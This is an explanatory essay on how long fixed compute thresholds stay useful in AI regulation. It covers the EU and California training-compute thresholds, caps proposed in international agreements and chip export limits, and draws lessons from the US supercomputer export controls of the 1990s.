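# How Long Compute Thresholds Can Remain Useful in AI Governance

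## What a compute threshold is and how it can stop working

A compute threshold is a rule that takes effect once an amount of computing passes a set number. The amount is usually the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model in AI laws, and the speed of a chip or computer in export law. *Article 51* of the EU AI Act (European Commission text) sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, and *California SB 53* (2025, AGORA archive text) sets it at 10^26. Both are fixed thresholds, which change only when someone amends them. But chips get cheaper and training methods improve, so the model that a given number of operations produces, and its price, change from year to year. How long a fixed threshold stays useful depends on what regulators use it for and on what counts as having stopped working.

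### Counting the operations

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of these operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, compares an amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, FLOP/s is the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate a single chip would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP, so developers run thousands of them in parallel.

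Training compute is the total number of operations over the whole of training. For large language models there is a short way to estimate it, which goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. A model consists of adjustable numbers called parameters, and it learns from text that the developer has cut into tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. For each token the model first computes a prediction. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so this forward pass costs about 2 operations per parameter. The training program then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, at about twice the cost, which adds 4 more. That makes 6 operations per parameter per token:

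C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model from July 2024 whose parameters anyone can download, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta published the same figure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The model's training compute is therefore almost four times the European threshold and a little over a third of the Californian one.

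The formula is an approximation that leaves out the computation used to relate each token to the others in the passage. That computation stays small as long as the model is large compared with the length of text it takes in at once. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, N is the number of parameters active for a given token. *ÜberWeb* (2026) follows this convention in its table of open models.

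Because the formula multiplies parameters by tokens, a smaller model can take more compute to train than a larger one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include worked examples in an annex. In one, a model with 3.8 billion parameters is trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. In another, a model with 600 million parameters, about a sixth as many, is trained on 36 trillion tokens, which takes 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly twice as much.

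Developers can also estimate compute from hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that peak they achieved. In another of the annex's examples, an image generator took 200,000 chip-hours on A100s. At a peak of 300 trillion FLOP/s per chip and 50% utilisation, that is about 10^23 FLOP. The European Commission accepts either method if the estimate is accurate to within 30%. An error of that size is harmless for most models, since their compute differs by factors of ten, but it matters to a developer whose estimate is 9 × 10^24, just below the 10^25 threshold.

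Which operations to include in the total is more debatable. The Commission's guidelines count fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including data the developer discards. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. California counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, the first and largest stage. They argue that the evidence linking compute to performance concerns that stage, and that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the compute total in the models they looked at.

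### Why regulators chose compute

Counting compute is useful to a regulator only if compute is linked to capability. Kaplan and colleagues measured how a language model's loss, its error in predicting text, changes with scale. When developers divide their compute well between parameters and data, loss is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is training compute, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. The trends held across several orders of magnitude, and models with lower loss also tend to do better at practical tasks.

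A regulator can learn something about a model before it is trained, because developers set the number of parameters and training tokens when they plan a run, and training compute can be estimated from those. After training, an outsider can check the estimate against chip-hours, which cloud companies already record for billing, without seeing the model's design or data. Capability tests are closer to what regulators care about, but they come after the developer has paid for training, they follow no common standard, and a developer can aim for a particular score. Training compute also does well on the three criteria that California's Department of Technology must weigh when it reviews SB 53's definitions each year: how early a developer can tell that the law covers it, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

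Compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^25 run cost about $7 million in 2024 and a 10^26 run about $70 million, counting only chip rental for the final run, at a price they call optimistic. A threshold in that range exempts universities and small firms and applies to companies that can afford to comply. Compute also requires physical hardware, which matters most when a rule is meant to stop someone. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, whereas only a few firms make AI chips, governments can withhold them from buyers, and thousands of them running together draw conspicuous amounts of power.

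Compute is only indirectly linked to danger, which weakens the case for using it as a threshold. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is loose, and Heim and Koessler themselves call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Loss can fall smoothly while an ability appears abruptly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts that early models in the development of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some dangerous models also need very little compute. When researchers used MegaSyn, a drug-design tool, to look for the most toxic molecules, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. A threshold for general-purpose models is unlikely to cover a tool like that, so missing one is not a sign that the threshold has become outdated.

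### Filters, caps and limits on hardware

Regulators and would-be regulators put compute to three uses, and they tolerate error very differently.

A threshold used as a filter, like the European one, selects models for scrutiny. A company whose model passes 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission, test the model, and assess and reduce its risks, but it may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. Mistakes can therefore be corrected, with some paperwork or delay. Heim and Koessler defend this use of thresholds, with more exact tests used to decide what a company must do next.

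A cap forbids training runs above a threshold. No AI law mentioned so far contains a cap, but several proposals for international agreements do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. To make this enforceable, it would also ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities. It would restrict research on algorithms too, because Scher and colleagues expect models at the cap to grow more capable as methods improve.

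Nobody has a firm basis for choosing the level of a cap. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, and four of them specify thresholds. One of the four limits training compute to 10^24 FLOP, one to 10^25 and two to 10^27, a thousandfold spread in absolute limits. Scher and colleagues admit that no one knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, and they choose a low number because they think setting it too high would do enormous harm. A cap has to be set more accurately than a filter because nobody takes a second look at the runs it allows.

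The third use is a performance limit on exported chips. In a January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the US agency for export controls, moved applications to export certain chips to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second and a "total processing performance", a score that combines its speed with the precision of its arithmetic, below 21,000. Nvidia's H200 meets both conditions.

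In the hardware formula above, training compute is chips times seconds times speed times utilisation, and the export rule limits only the speed. A buyer can compensate with more chips or more months, so the rule makes a large run slower and more expensive but does not cap its size. A buyer can also rent chips instead of owning them. The agency's interim rule of November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), adds restrictions on exports to overseas data centres that rent out significant amounts of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in a group of restricted countries that includes China.

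### Missing the target and catching too much

A threshold can fail by under-inclusion, when models that the rule was meant to cover fall below it. Scher and colleagues describe DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B as near the frontier in late 2025. Training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, both below the European threshold of 10^25. A filter meant to cover every model of roughly that ability would have missed them unless the Commission designated them individually.

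The opposite failure is over-inclusion, when a threshold covers models or products it was not meant to cover. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that only two models had used more than 10^23 FLOP in 2017, but more than 200 had by the time of the article. A legislature that set its threshold at 10^23 FLOP in 2017 to monitor the largest models would have ended up monitoring a hundred times as many, most of them no longer considered exceptional.

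Both examples assume something about which models the threshold is meant to capture, and laws are not always clear about this. One possible target is the frontier at any given time. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains the 10^25 figure as a way to capture the most advanced models, and adds that the set may change over time. If that is the target, omitting DeepSeek-R1 is arguably not a failure, because the model was near the frontier but not at it. The other possible target is a level of ability that is dangerous no matter how many better models exist. A threshold can keep serving one of these aims long after it has failed the other. SB 53 leans towards the first, since its yearly review is supposed to keep the definition on models at the frontier. But the legislature acknowledges in its findings that models behind the frontier may come to pose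 catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

A threshold remains *meaningful* if it still catches most of what it was meant to catch, catches little else, and can be enforced with the resources regulators have. For models, the first two conditions can be measured as fractions. Let T be the set of models that the rule is meant to reach and A the set above the threshold. Coverage is the share of T that lies in A, and precision is the share of A that belongs to T. In the 2017 example, if the aim was always to watch the two largest models, coverage stays at 100% while precision falls from 100% to about 1%. For exported hardware, which involves products and buyers, the two questions are whether the limit still stops the machines that worry the exporting government and how much ordinary trade it also stops.

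The third condition depends on the size of A and on how much work each case takes. Two hundred notifications a year might be a nuisance for an office that only has to file them and read a few closely, but two hundred training permits, each with inspectors on site, would be much more work.

The right values for "most" and "much else" depend on the threshold's purpose. A filter that catches four-fifths of its targets may be good enough if regulators can designate the rest, but a cap with the same coverage allows a fifth of the runs it was meant to prevent.

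## How cheaper chips and better algorithms weaken a fixed threshold

Better training methods and data let developers build models that regulators care about while using less compute than a fixed threshold. Meanwhile, chips get cheaper, so developers whom nobody meant to regulate can afford enough compute to cross it. Regulators could lower the threshold to correct for better algorithms or raise it to correct for cheaper chips, but they can't do both with a single number.

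### How long a margin lasts

Let g be the factor by which the training compute needed for a given capability falls each year. A capability that takes C operations today will take C/g in a year and C/g^t in t years. Now suppose a legislature worries about a capability that currently takes R times the threshold. Developers can produce it without crossing the threshold once R/g^t has fallen to 1, which happens after

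t = ln R / ln g

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and a capability that takes 10^26, R is 10. The margin then lasts about 2.1 years if g is 3, 1.0 year if g is 10, and 0.56 years, or less than seven months, if g is 60. Published estimates really do differ that much: *The Closing Window* (2026) cites a range from 3 to 60.

The time a margin lasts grows with the logarithm of its size, so at g = 3 a hundredfold margin lasts 4.2 years, only twice as long as a tenfold one. A legislature that sets its threshold ten times lower gains 2.1 years but has to deal with every model between the two thresholds from the first day.

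The formula gives the date when a developer with the best methods could fall below the threshold. Others will take longer to catch up, so coverage probably declines gradually rather than all at once. But developers have good reason to catch up. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 newsletter essay, contrasts compute with bank size, which American law also uses as a trigger for stricter rules. Banks generally want to grow, whereas developers would want to use less compute even without regulation because it is an expense.

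### Why the largest developers still get there first

It would be easy to conclude that falling costs put everyone on a level. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why they need not. In their model, money buys operations and operations produce performance:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money spent on training compute, f_h converts dollars into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance, such as accuracy on a test. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a.

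Cheaper chips and better algorithms have an *access effect*, meaning that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. Training a program to classify pictures in ImageNet, a standard image collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. They also have a *performance effect*, meaning that a given budget buys a better model, whether that budget is $100,000 or $100 million.

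Pilz and colleagues describe three developers with large, medium and small budgets, none of whom can at first train a model with some capability X. As efficiency improves, the largest spender reaches X, then the medium one, and eventually an individual. By then the largest spender has moved on to something more capable. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* (Heim and Pilz) calls the interval between the leader's discovery of a capability and its reproduction by many smaller groups the "critical period".

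The formula for the margin also gives a rough length for this period. If a dollar buys h times as much compute each year, the cost of a capability falls by a factor of g × h a year. If g = 3 and h = 1.4, which means compute per dollar doubles about every two years, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget follows about 1.6 years behind, and one with a thousandth about 4.8 years behind.

This assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone has the same methods, and that developers can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions. Leading companies have raised their spending faster than others and increasingly keep their methods secret, which lengthens their lead. If a model's parameters are published or stolen, others can use the model without waiting until they can train their own. A lead also shrinks when there is little left to improve.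 Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and bigger budgets have improved them very little since.

### Two trends, opposite corrections

In this framework, a compute threshold fixes the number of training operations, so the performance of a model at the threshold depends only on algorithms, and its training cost depends only on hardware prices. Heim and Koessler draw the same distinction in terms of risk. Better algorithms make a model trained with 10^25 FLOP more capable and so potentially more dangerous. Cheaper hardware does not change how dangerous that model is, but more developers can afford to train one.

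The EU AI Act directs the Commission to amend its threshold in light of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", as though the two had the same effect. Heim and Koessler suspect a misunderstanding. They argue that cheaper hardware can be a reason to change the number because it affects the burden on developers and regulators, not because it changes what the models can do.

Some arithmetic shows how far apart the corrections are. Start with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and Heim and Koessler's estimate of $7 million for a run of that size. Let the compute needed for a given capability fall threefold a year, let compute per dollar double every two years, as Pilz and colleagues report for AI chips from 2006 to 2021, and let the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, the rate that Heim and Koessler give. After three years a regulator could be in any of these positions:

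| What the regulator has done | Threshold (FLOP) | Cost of a run at the threshold | Compute the same capability took at the start (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered it in step with algorithms | 3.7 × 10^23 | $92,000 | 10^25 |
| Left it alone | 10^25 | $2.5 million | 2.7 × 10^26 |
| Raised it to keep the cost constant | 2.8 × 10^25 | $7 million | 7.6 × 10^26 |
| Raised it in step with the largest runs | 6.4 × 10^26 | $160 million | 1.7 × 10^28 |

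If a regulator lowers the threshold to keep covering the capability that prompted the rule, the rule will also cover training runs that cost $92,000. A university laboratory or a small start-up can afford that, and compute thresholds were attractive partly because they spared such developers. Raising the threshold to keep pace with the largest runs would limit the rule to companies that can spend $160 million. It would also exempt models with capabilities that would have required over a thousand times the original threshold when the law was passed. Leaving the threshold unchanged causes both problems to a lesser degree.

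Heim and Koessler call this a possible "regulatory dilemma", and they acknowledge that raising the threshold to reduce the regulatory burden also means accepting more risk. Hyperdimensional's essay argues that it is a reason to stop using compute to trigger regulation of models. If the threshold rises with the frontier, the essay argues, it applies only to the largest firms, which already take safety seriously, while smaller firms soon reach the same capabilities unobserved. If the threshold stays fixed, much of the industry ends up under government oversight.

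Evidence that models are harmless is another reason to raise a threshold, apart from cost. Regulators set these thresholds partly because nobody knew what models of a certain size might do. If tests show that models just above the threshold are harmless, there is little reason to examine more like them. Heim and Koessler therefore expect a precautionary threshold to rise as knowledge improves.

### Absolute ability or distance from the frontier

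Lowering the threshold as algorithms improve makes sense if a given capability stays as dangerous as it was when the law took effect. The main dispute is whether it does, and the answer seems to depend on the danger.

In computer security, having the better model may matter a great deal. If software companies can search their own code with a stronger model than attackers have, they may find and repair the weaknesses first. A model that was alarming when it led the field would then be much less so two years later, and a threshold that follows the frontier might be enough. Biology looks less favourable. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein-predicting model may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. If so, a model good enough to design such agents would remain dangerous however many better ones exist.

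Even where defence is possible, developers may not build defensive tools unless governments pay for them, and defenders need permission to run those tools inside sensitive networks. Defenders also have a smaller advantage against a state or a rich company than against an individual, because states and rich companies will have models closer to the frontier.

Heim and Koessler conclude that algorithmic progress sets only an upper limit on how fast a threshold may have to come down. This fits into the formula. Suppose that society adapts, so that the level of capability that counts as dangerous rises each year, and let a be the yearly factor by which it rises, measured as the compute needed with unchanged methods. The margin then lasts

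t = ln R / ln(g/a)

years, as long as g is larger than a. With g = 3 and a = 1.5, a tenfold margin lasts 3.3 years instead of 2.1. If a equals g, adaptation keeps pace and the margin never runs out. If a is below 1, perhaps because malicious users have become more numerous or more skilled, it runs out sooner than the simple formula predicts. Unfortunately a is much harder to measure than g, and there is little reason to expect it to be the same for cyberattacks and for pathogens.

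A threshold that follows the frontier would let a regulator know roughly how much work to expect. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast a steady median of 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of a "boiling frog" dynamic when organisations judge a model's risk against a shifting baseline. Each model may look only slightly riskier than those already available, while the total risk rises unnoticed. The warning is about companies' risk assessments, but it applies equally to a threshold defined by the best models of the day.

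The usefulness of a fixed threshold depends largely on whether the regulator wants to detect a danger or contain it. Since the largest developers usually reach new capabilities first, a threshold near the frontier can detect them, even if the danger depends on a model's absolute capability rather than its lead over other models. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 defence of thresholds in Transformer, roughly proposes testing every model above the threshold and raising the threshold if nothing dangerous turns up. The article leaves open what to do in the long run, as smaller models gain the same capabilities. By then the regulator knows about the danger, but the threshold no longer covers everyone who can create it. The regulator can use the time before the capabilities spread to prepare, for example by requiring companies that synthesise DNA to screen their orders.

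A cap on training leaves less room for this approach, because the cap is meant to stop anyone from building a dangerous model at all. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which argues for a pause on training above a threshold, predicts that new methods will soon make any fixed number outdated and proposes using capability tests to decide where to move it. Moving the threshold works only while the training runs it targets need hardware that inspectors can find. Lowering it further would achieve nothing if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip, which is the end point *The Closing Window* describes.

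### Whether compute was ever a good enough proxy

All of this assumes that compute indicated danger reasonably well to begin with, which *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) denies. Hooker argues that fixed limits work for birth weight or blood alcohol because those distributions hardly change from year to year, while the relationship between compute and performance changes quickly. None of the policies Hooker examined had justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26.

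Some of Hooker's evidence against compute thresholds is weaker than it first appears. Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, as Aya 23 8B did BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. But these comparisons count parameters, not compute, and the smaller models were also newer. Since g describes newer models beating older, larger ones, these cases show that thresholds decay, but they are weak evidence on whether compute separates strong models from weak ones within the same year.

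Hooker's evidence on prediction is harder to rebut. Researchers can forecast a model's loss far better than the abilities that will appear at a given scale. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM used six times that many, but Hooker judged that it didn't pose a clearly different risk from earlier models. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer based on Hooker's essay, adds that risk depends on a model's training data, safety work and setting of use, as well as its capability. Cohere, whose research arm Hooker led, has a commercial interest in this debate because it develops language models.

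Heim and Koessler would use compute only to choose which models to examine more closely, and they reply that Hooker holds thresholds to a standard that this use does not require. Transformer's article argues that without a first filter, a regulator would have to demand expensive tests of every new model, including thousands that obviously pose no such danger. If the filter catches a harmless model, the consequences may be minor. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) observes that when a rule only requires registration, an imprecise threshold means some companies do more paperwork than regulators intended.

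That reply is convincing for registration but less so for heavier duties. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that a developer above the threshold should need a regulator's authorisation before starting to train, and it lists the threshold's possible failure to filter out safe models among the proposal's five major challenges. Later tests can clear a harmless model that the threshold caught by mistake, but nobody is obliged to run them on models below the threshold, so they won't catch a dangerous one there. The Commission's power to designate such models individually helps only if the Commission learns about them some other way.

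## Export limits on supercomputers and AI chips

American officials set numerical limits on exported computers long before anyone proposed one for AI models. They wanted to keep powerful machines away from weapons programmes in countries such as China and Russia. As computers got faster, the government repeatedly changed the limits and published most of the changes in the *Federal Register*, its official journal. Readers can use the dates and figures to calculate how fast a compute limit rose while a government was trying to keep it useful.

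### How officials scored a computer

Until 2006 the score was *composite theoretical performance*, in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), a rule from the Commerce Department agency that then ran export controls, sets out the calculation. It starts with each computing element, typically one arithmetic unit, and the time t in microseconds that the element needs for a basic operation. If the element works only with fixed-point numbers, such as integers, that operation is an addition and the rate is

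R = 1 / (3t)

An element that adds two numbers in a hundredth of a microsecond scores about 33. The exporter then adjusts this rate for word length, the number of bits in the numbers the element handles, and combines the results for all the elements in the machine. The method for combining them depends on whether the elements share memory.

An exporter could calculate a computer's score from its design alone. But the score measures raw speed, and GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) points out that it does not give a machine's actual performance on a particular task. GAO, then the General Accounting Office, is the auditing agency of the US Congress and reviewed the computer limits repeatedly between 1998 and 2006.

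### From 195 to 190,000

In the early 1990s, a computer rated at 195 MTOPS or more legally counted as a supercomputer. Restrictions on ordinary exports began above 12.5 MTOPS, according to HPC Select News' *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (1993). In September 1993, the Clinton administration lifted those restrictions for machines up to 194 MTOPS and announced that it would raise the supercomputer threshold to 2,000. Raising the threshold required Japan's agreement because the United States and Japan had coordinated their supercomputer exports since 1984. By February 1994, the two governments had agreed on 1,500, though the United States was still asking for 2,000.

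The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) then replaced the single threshold with four tiers of countries. Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, could buy any computer without a licence. Tier 2 countries needed a licence above 10,000 MTOPS, and Tier 4, the countries Washington regarded as terrorist states, could buy almost none. Johnson (2000), testifying to the Senate for GAO, counted 50 countries in Tier 3, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Civilian buyers there could buy computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, while buyers with links to the military or to weapons proliferation needed a licence from 2,000 MTOPS.

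The table shows how the civilian limit for Tier 3 changed after 1996. The 1999 figures come from a White House fact sheet. The later ones come from the bureau's rules: *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (March 2000), a rule with the same title (October 2000), *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001), and a rule from March 2002.

| Announced | Rule published | Limit (MTOPS) | What the limit applied to |
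|---|---|---|---|
| – | In force until February 1994 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| September 1993 | February 1994 | 1,500 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| October 1995 | January 1996 | 7,000 | Tier 3, civilian buyers (military: 2,000) |
| July 1999 | August 1999 | 12,300 | Tier 3, civilian buyers (military: 6,500, from early 2000) |
| February 2000 | March 2000 | 20,000 | Tier 3, civilian buyers |
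| August 2000 | October 2000 | 28,000 | Tier 3 |
| January 2001 | January 2001 | 85,000 | Tier 3 |
| January 2002 | March 2002 | 190,000 | Tier 3 |

If a limit rises from L₁ to L₂ in T years, its doubling time is

d = T × ln 2 / ln(L₂/L₁)

The limit rose from 7,000 in January 1996 to 190,000 in March 2002, a 27-fold increase in 6.1 years, so it doubled about every 15 months. Starting from 1,500 in February 1994 gives a doubling time of 14 months, although that mixes two kinds of limit. Starting from 195 gives less than 10 months, but that exaggerates the pace because 195 was already badly out of date when the government dropped it.

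The increases behind these averages were very uneven. The civilian limit less than doubled between the rules of January 1996 and August 1999, then rose more than fifteenfold in under three years, doubling about every eight months. President Clinton had promised in July 1999 to review the limits every six months (Federal Register, 2000), and the next three increases came seven, six and five months apart. The government was probably catching up after waiting too long, since it's unlikely that computers suddenly improved at twice their usual speed in 1999.

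### A limit between two bounds

Whether an export limit is worth having depends only partly on how fast computers improve. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study that the Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned, developed a test for whether a limit is justified. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998) applied the test again and set out its three premises. First, there must be problems of great importance to national security that nobody can solve properly without a high-performance computer. Second, some country of concern must have the scientists and the military means to pursue them. Third, the computers must have features that make control possible.

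Let A be the performance that some military application needs, and U the level up to which computers are already uncontrollable. A limit L protects that application only if

U ≤ L ≤ A

If the export limit (L) is above the performance an application needs (A), the buyer can legally import a machine that is good enough. If L is below the performance the buyer can get despite the controls (U), officials spend time on machines they cannot keep from the buyer. Once U exceeds A, no limit can keep the buyer from running that application, however often the government revises the limit.

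According to GAO, the 1995 study found that American computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable and that those up to 7,000 would be by 1997. It also found that many applications in American national security programmes needed either about 7,000 MTOPS or at least 10,000. The 7,000 limit for civilian buyers matched the forecast for 1997 and left no room for growth after that, yet it stayed in place until August 1999. If the uncontrollable level had kept rising at the forecast rate, it would have passed 10,000 around 1998. There would still have been a case for control, because some applications needed even more power, but the number of applications that a limit could protect was shrinking.

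Goodman and colleagues judged whether a computer was "uncontrollable" by weighing the difficulty of tracking machines against what government and industry would pay to track them, so control of an "uncontrollable" computer could still be physically possible. They considered a computer's power, size and base price, how easily a buyer could upgrade it, how many units the maker sold, and whether the maker sold them directly or through dealers. They estimated that a model became uncontrollable after two years on open sale, because by then the first owners were replacing their machines and the maker could lose track of the old ones.

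Upgrading and *clustering* raised the lower bound further. A buyer could import a machine below the limit and add processor boards later, and some designs allowed this without the maker's knowledge. A buyer could also connect many personal computers or workstations and split a problem between them. Suppose a laboratory links ten workstations of 2,000 MTOPS each and loses half their combined power to communication. For problems that divide well, it has the equivalent of a 10,000 MTOPS machine, though it bought no single machine near the civilian limit. Clustering helps with some problems more than others, so the lower bound differed between applications.

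In 1998 Goodman, Wolcott and Homer concluded that hardware controls were still viable, "although much weaker than in the past". Important applications were easy to find, but it was much harder to find one that met three conditions: a country of concern would pursue it effectively, it would suffer severely without a fast computer, and the United States could still control the computer it needed.

### GAO's objections

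GAO did not think the 1995 study justified the limits the government based on it. The study relied on information from computer companies, and GAO found no empirical evidence or analysis behind its claim that exports of certain machines could not be controlled. For instance, its estimate of how many units make a machine hard to track ranged from 200 to several thousand. The study also did not assess what countries of concern could do with the computers, although that was part of its assignment. Its principal author replied that the government did not collect the data. The Defense Department had not assessed the threat either, because nobody had asked it to. Officials could not explain why they set the military limit at 2,000 when the study had concluded that machines below 4,000 could not be controlled.

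The Energy Department studied the use of these computers in nuclear weapons work only in June 1998, two and a half years after the limits were raised. It found that the upper bound depended heavily on the user. China's weapons programme stood to gain most, especially under a ban on nuclear tests. India and Pakistan had tested devices that May, and could now use the test data to get more out of machines of only 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. A new nuclear state building a crude weapon could manage with personal computers. So A differed between countries, and it could fall without any change in the application or the hardware.

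GAO and the Commerce Department also disagreed about the lower bound. GAO assessed foreign availability, meaning whether a Tier 3 country could buy comparable machines elsewhere without restriction, and concluded that machines above 2,000 MTOPS were not readily available. Only Japanese companies competed with American makers worldwide, and both Japan and Germany had similar controls. Commerce dismissed foreign availability as a Cold War concept that made little sense in a global market. It also argued that many military applications ran well enough on computers whose export could not be controlled, and that computers were not a "choke point" for weapons production. When GAO asked for the research behind the last claim, Commerce could point only to the Stanford study.

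The two sides were partly answering different questions, because a country with no supplier outside the United States could still obtain American machines through dealers and resale. GAO asked agencies for cases in which a country of concern had illegally upgraded an American computer. They produced none, but they were not well placed to notice. American officials visited exported computers to check their location, not what their owners were running on them, and China had refused even those visits. Illegal sales had certainly occurred, including those of 17 American computers that reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

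There is also some evidence that the old limits had kept useful computers from foreign buyers. GAO put China's home-built machines at about 2,500 MTOPS and India's at about 2,000, and an Energy Department official told GAO that Russia had never built one above 2,000. Between January 1996 and September 1997, American companies sold 77 high-performance computers to China and 19 to India without individual licences. Most of the machines exported worldwide in that period scored between 2,000 and 5,000 MTOPS. The government raised the limit because it thought control had become too costly, but the limit could still have slowed some buyers until then.

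It is unclear how much the old limit slowed exports. In fiscal 1995, the last full year it applied, Commerce approved 395 licences for high-performance computers and denied one. Exporters may not have applied for licences they expected Commerce to deny, and a licence could carry conditions, such as inspections of the computer's logs. But Commerce officials told GAO that they no longer reviewed logs and relied on exporters to monitor the conditions.

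GAO also criticized later increases in the limit. In December 2000 it reviewed the increase to 28,000 MTOPS and concluded that MTOPS limits were "outdated and no longer a valid means for controlling computing technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *Clinton Revises Computer Export Control Regulations*. The government had not considered clustering when it set the new levels, and GAO wanted a panel of experts to find an alternative. GAO made much the same complaint in *Export Controls* (2002), when the limit was 190,000 MTOPS. The government had based its justification on how widely available such computers were, and GAO asked for a more thorough analysis.

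The government kept remeasuring U but never properly measured A. This is understandable, because it is easier to catalogue computers than to list what a foreign weapons laboratory could do with them. But a regulator who tracks only U, the lower bound, will raise the limit whenever computers on the market get faster, and won't notice when the limit becomes too high to protect anything.

### A desktop computer crosses the line

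By mid-1999, consumer computers were approaching the 2,000 MTOPS level. At a briefing in July, Bureau of Export Administration officials predicted that by the autumn anyone could order a laptop above that level by mail for a few thousand dollars. Individual processors on sale already scored more than 1,200 MTOPS, and manufacturers were shipping such chips by the million. The next year's processors would score between 2,500 and more than 5,000.

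A 1997 law, reproduced in the notes to the U.S. Code, required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS to any buyer in Tier 3, and gave the government ten days to object. To change this notification level, the President had to report to Congress and then wait about 180 days, as the Bureau of Export Administration (1999) explains. President Clinton sent the report on 26 July 1999. The civilian licence limit rose at once, but the notification level and the military limit stayed at 2,000 MTOPS until early 2000.

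Apple released the Power Mac G4 in that interval, on 31 August. TechJunkie gives the 450 MHz model a rating of 2,775 MTOPS. Apple used the problem in its advertising, saying that the American government had classified a personal computer as a weapon, whereas Pentium PCs were "harmless". Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40* quotes the advertisement. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* describes the episode as a ban on sales in 50 countries.

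The official documents support a milder version. The civilian limit was already at 12,300, so an exporter selling a G4 to a civilian in China had to give notice and wait to see whether the government objected. Only a buyer with military or proliferation links needed a licence. The rule was still clearly over-inclusive, because it applied a national security procedure to a desktop computer. The 180-day waiting period made this worse. If chips improved two- to fourfold in a year, as the bureau expected, they would improve by a factor of 1.4 to 2 during those 180 days.

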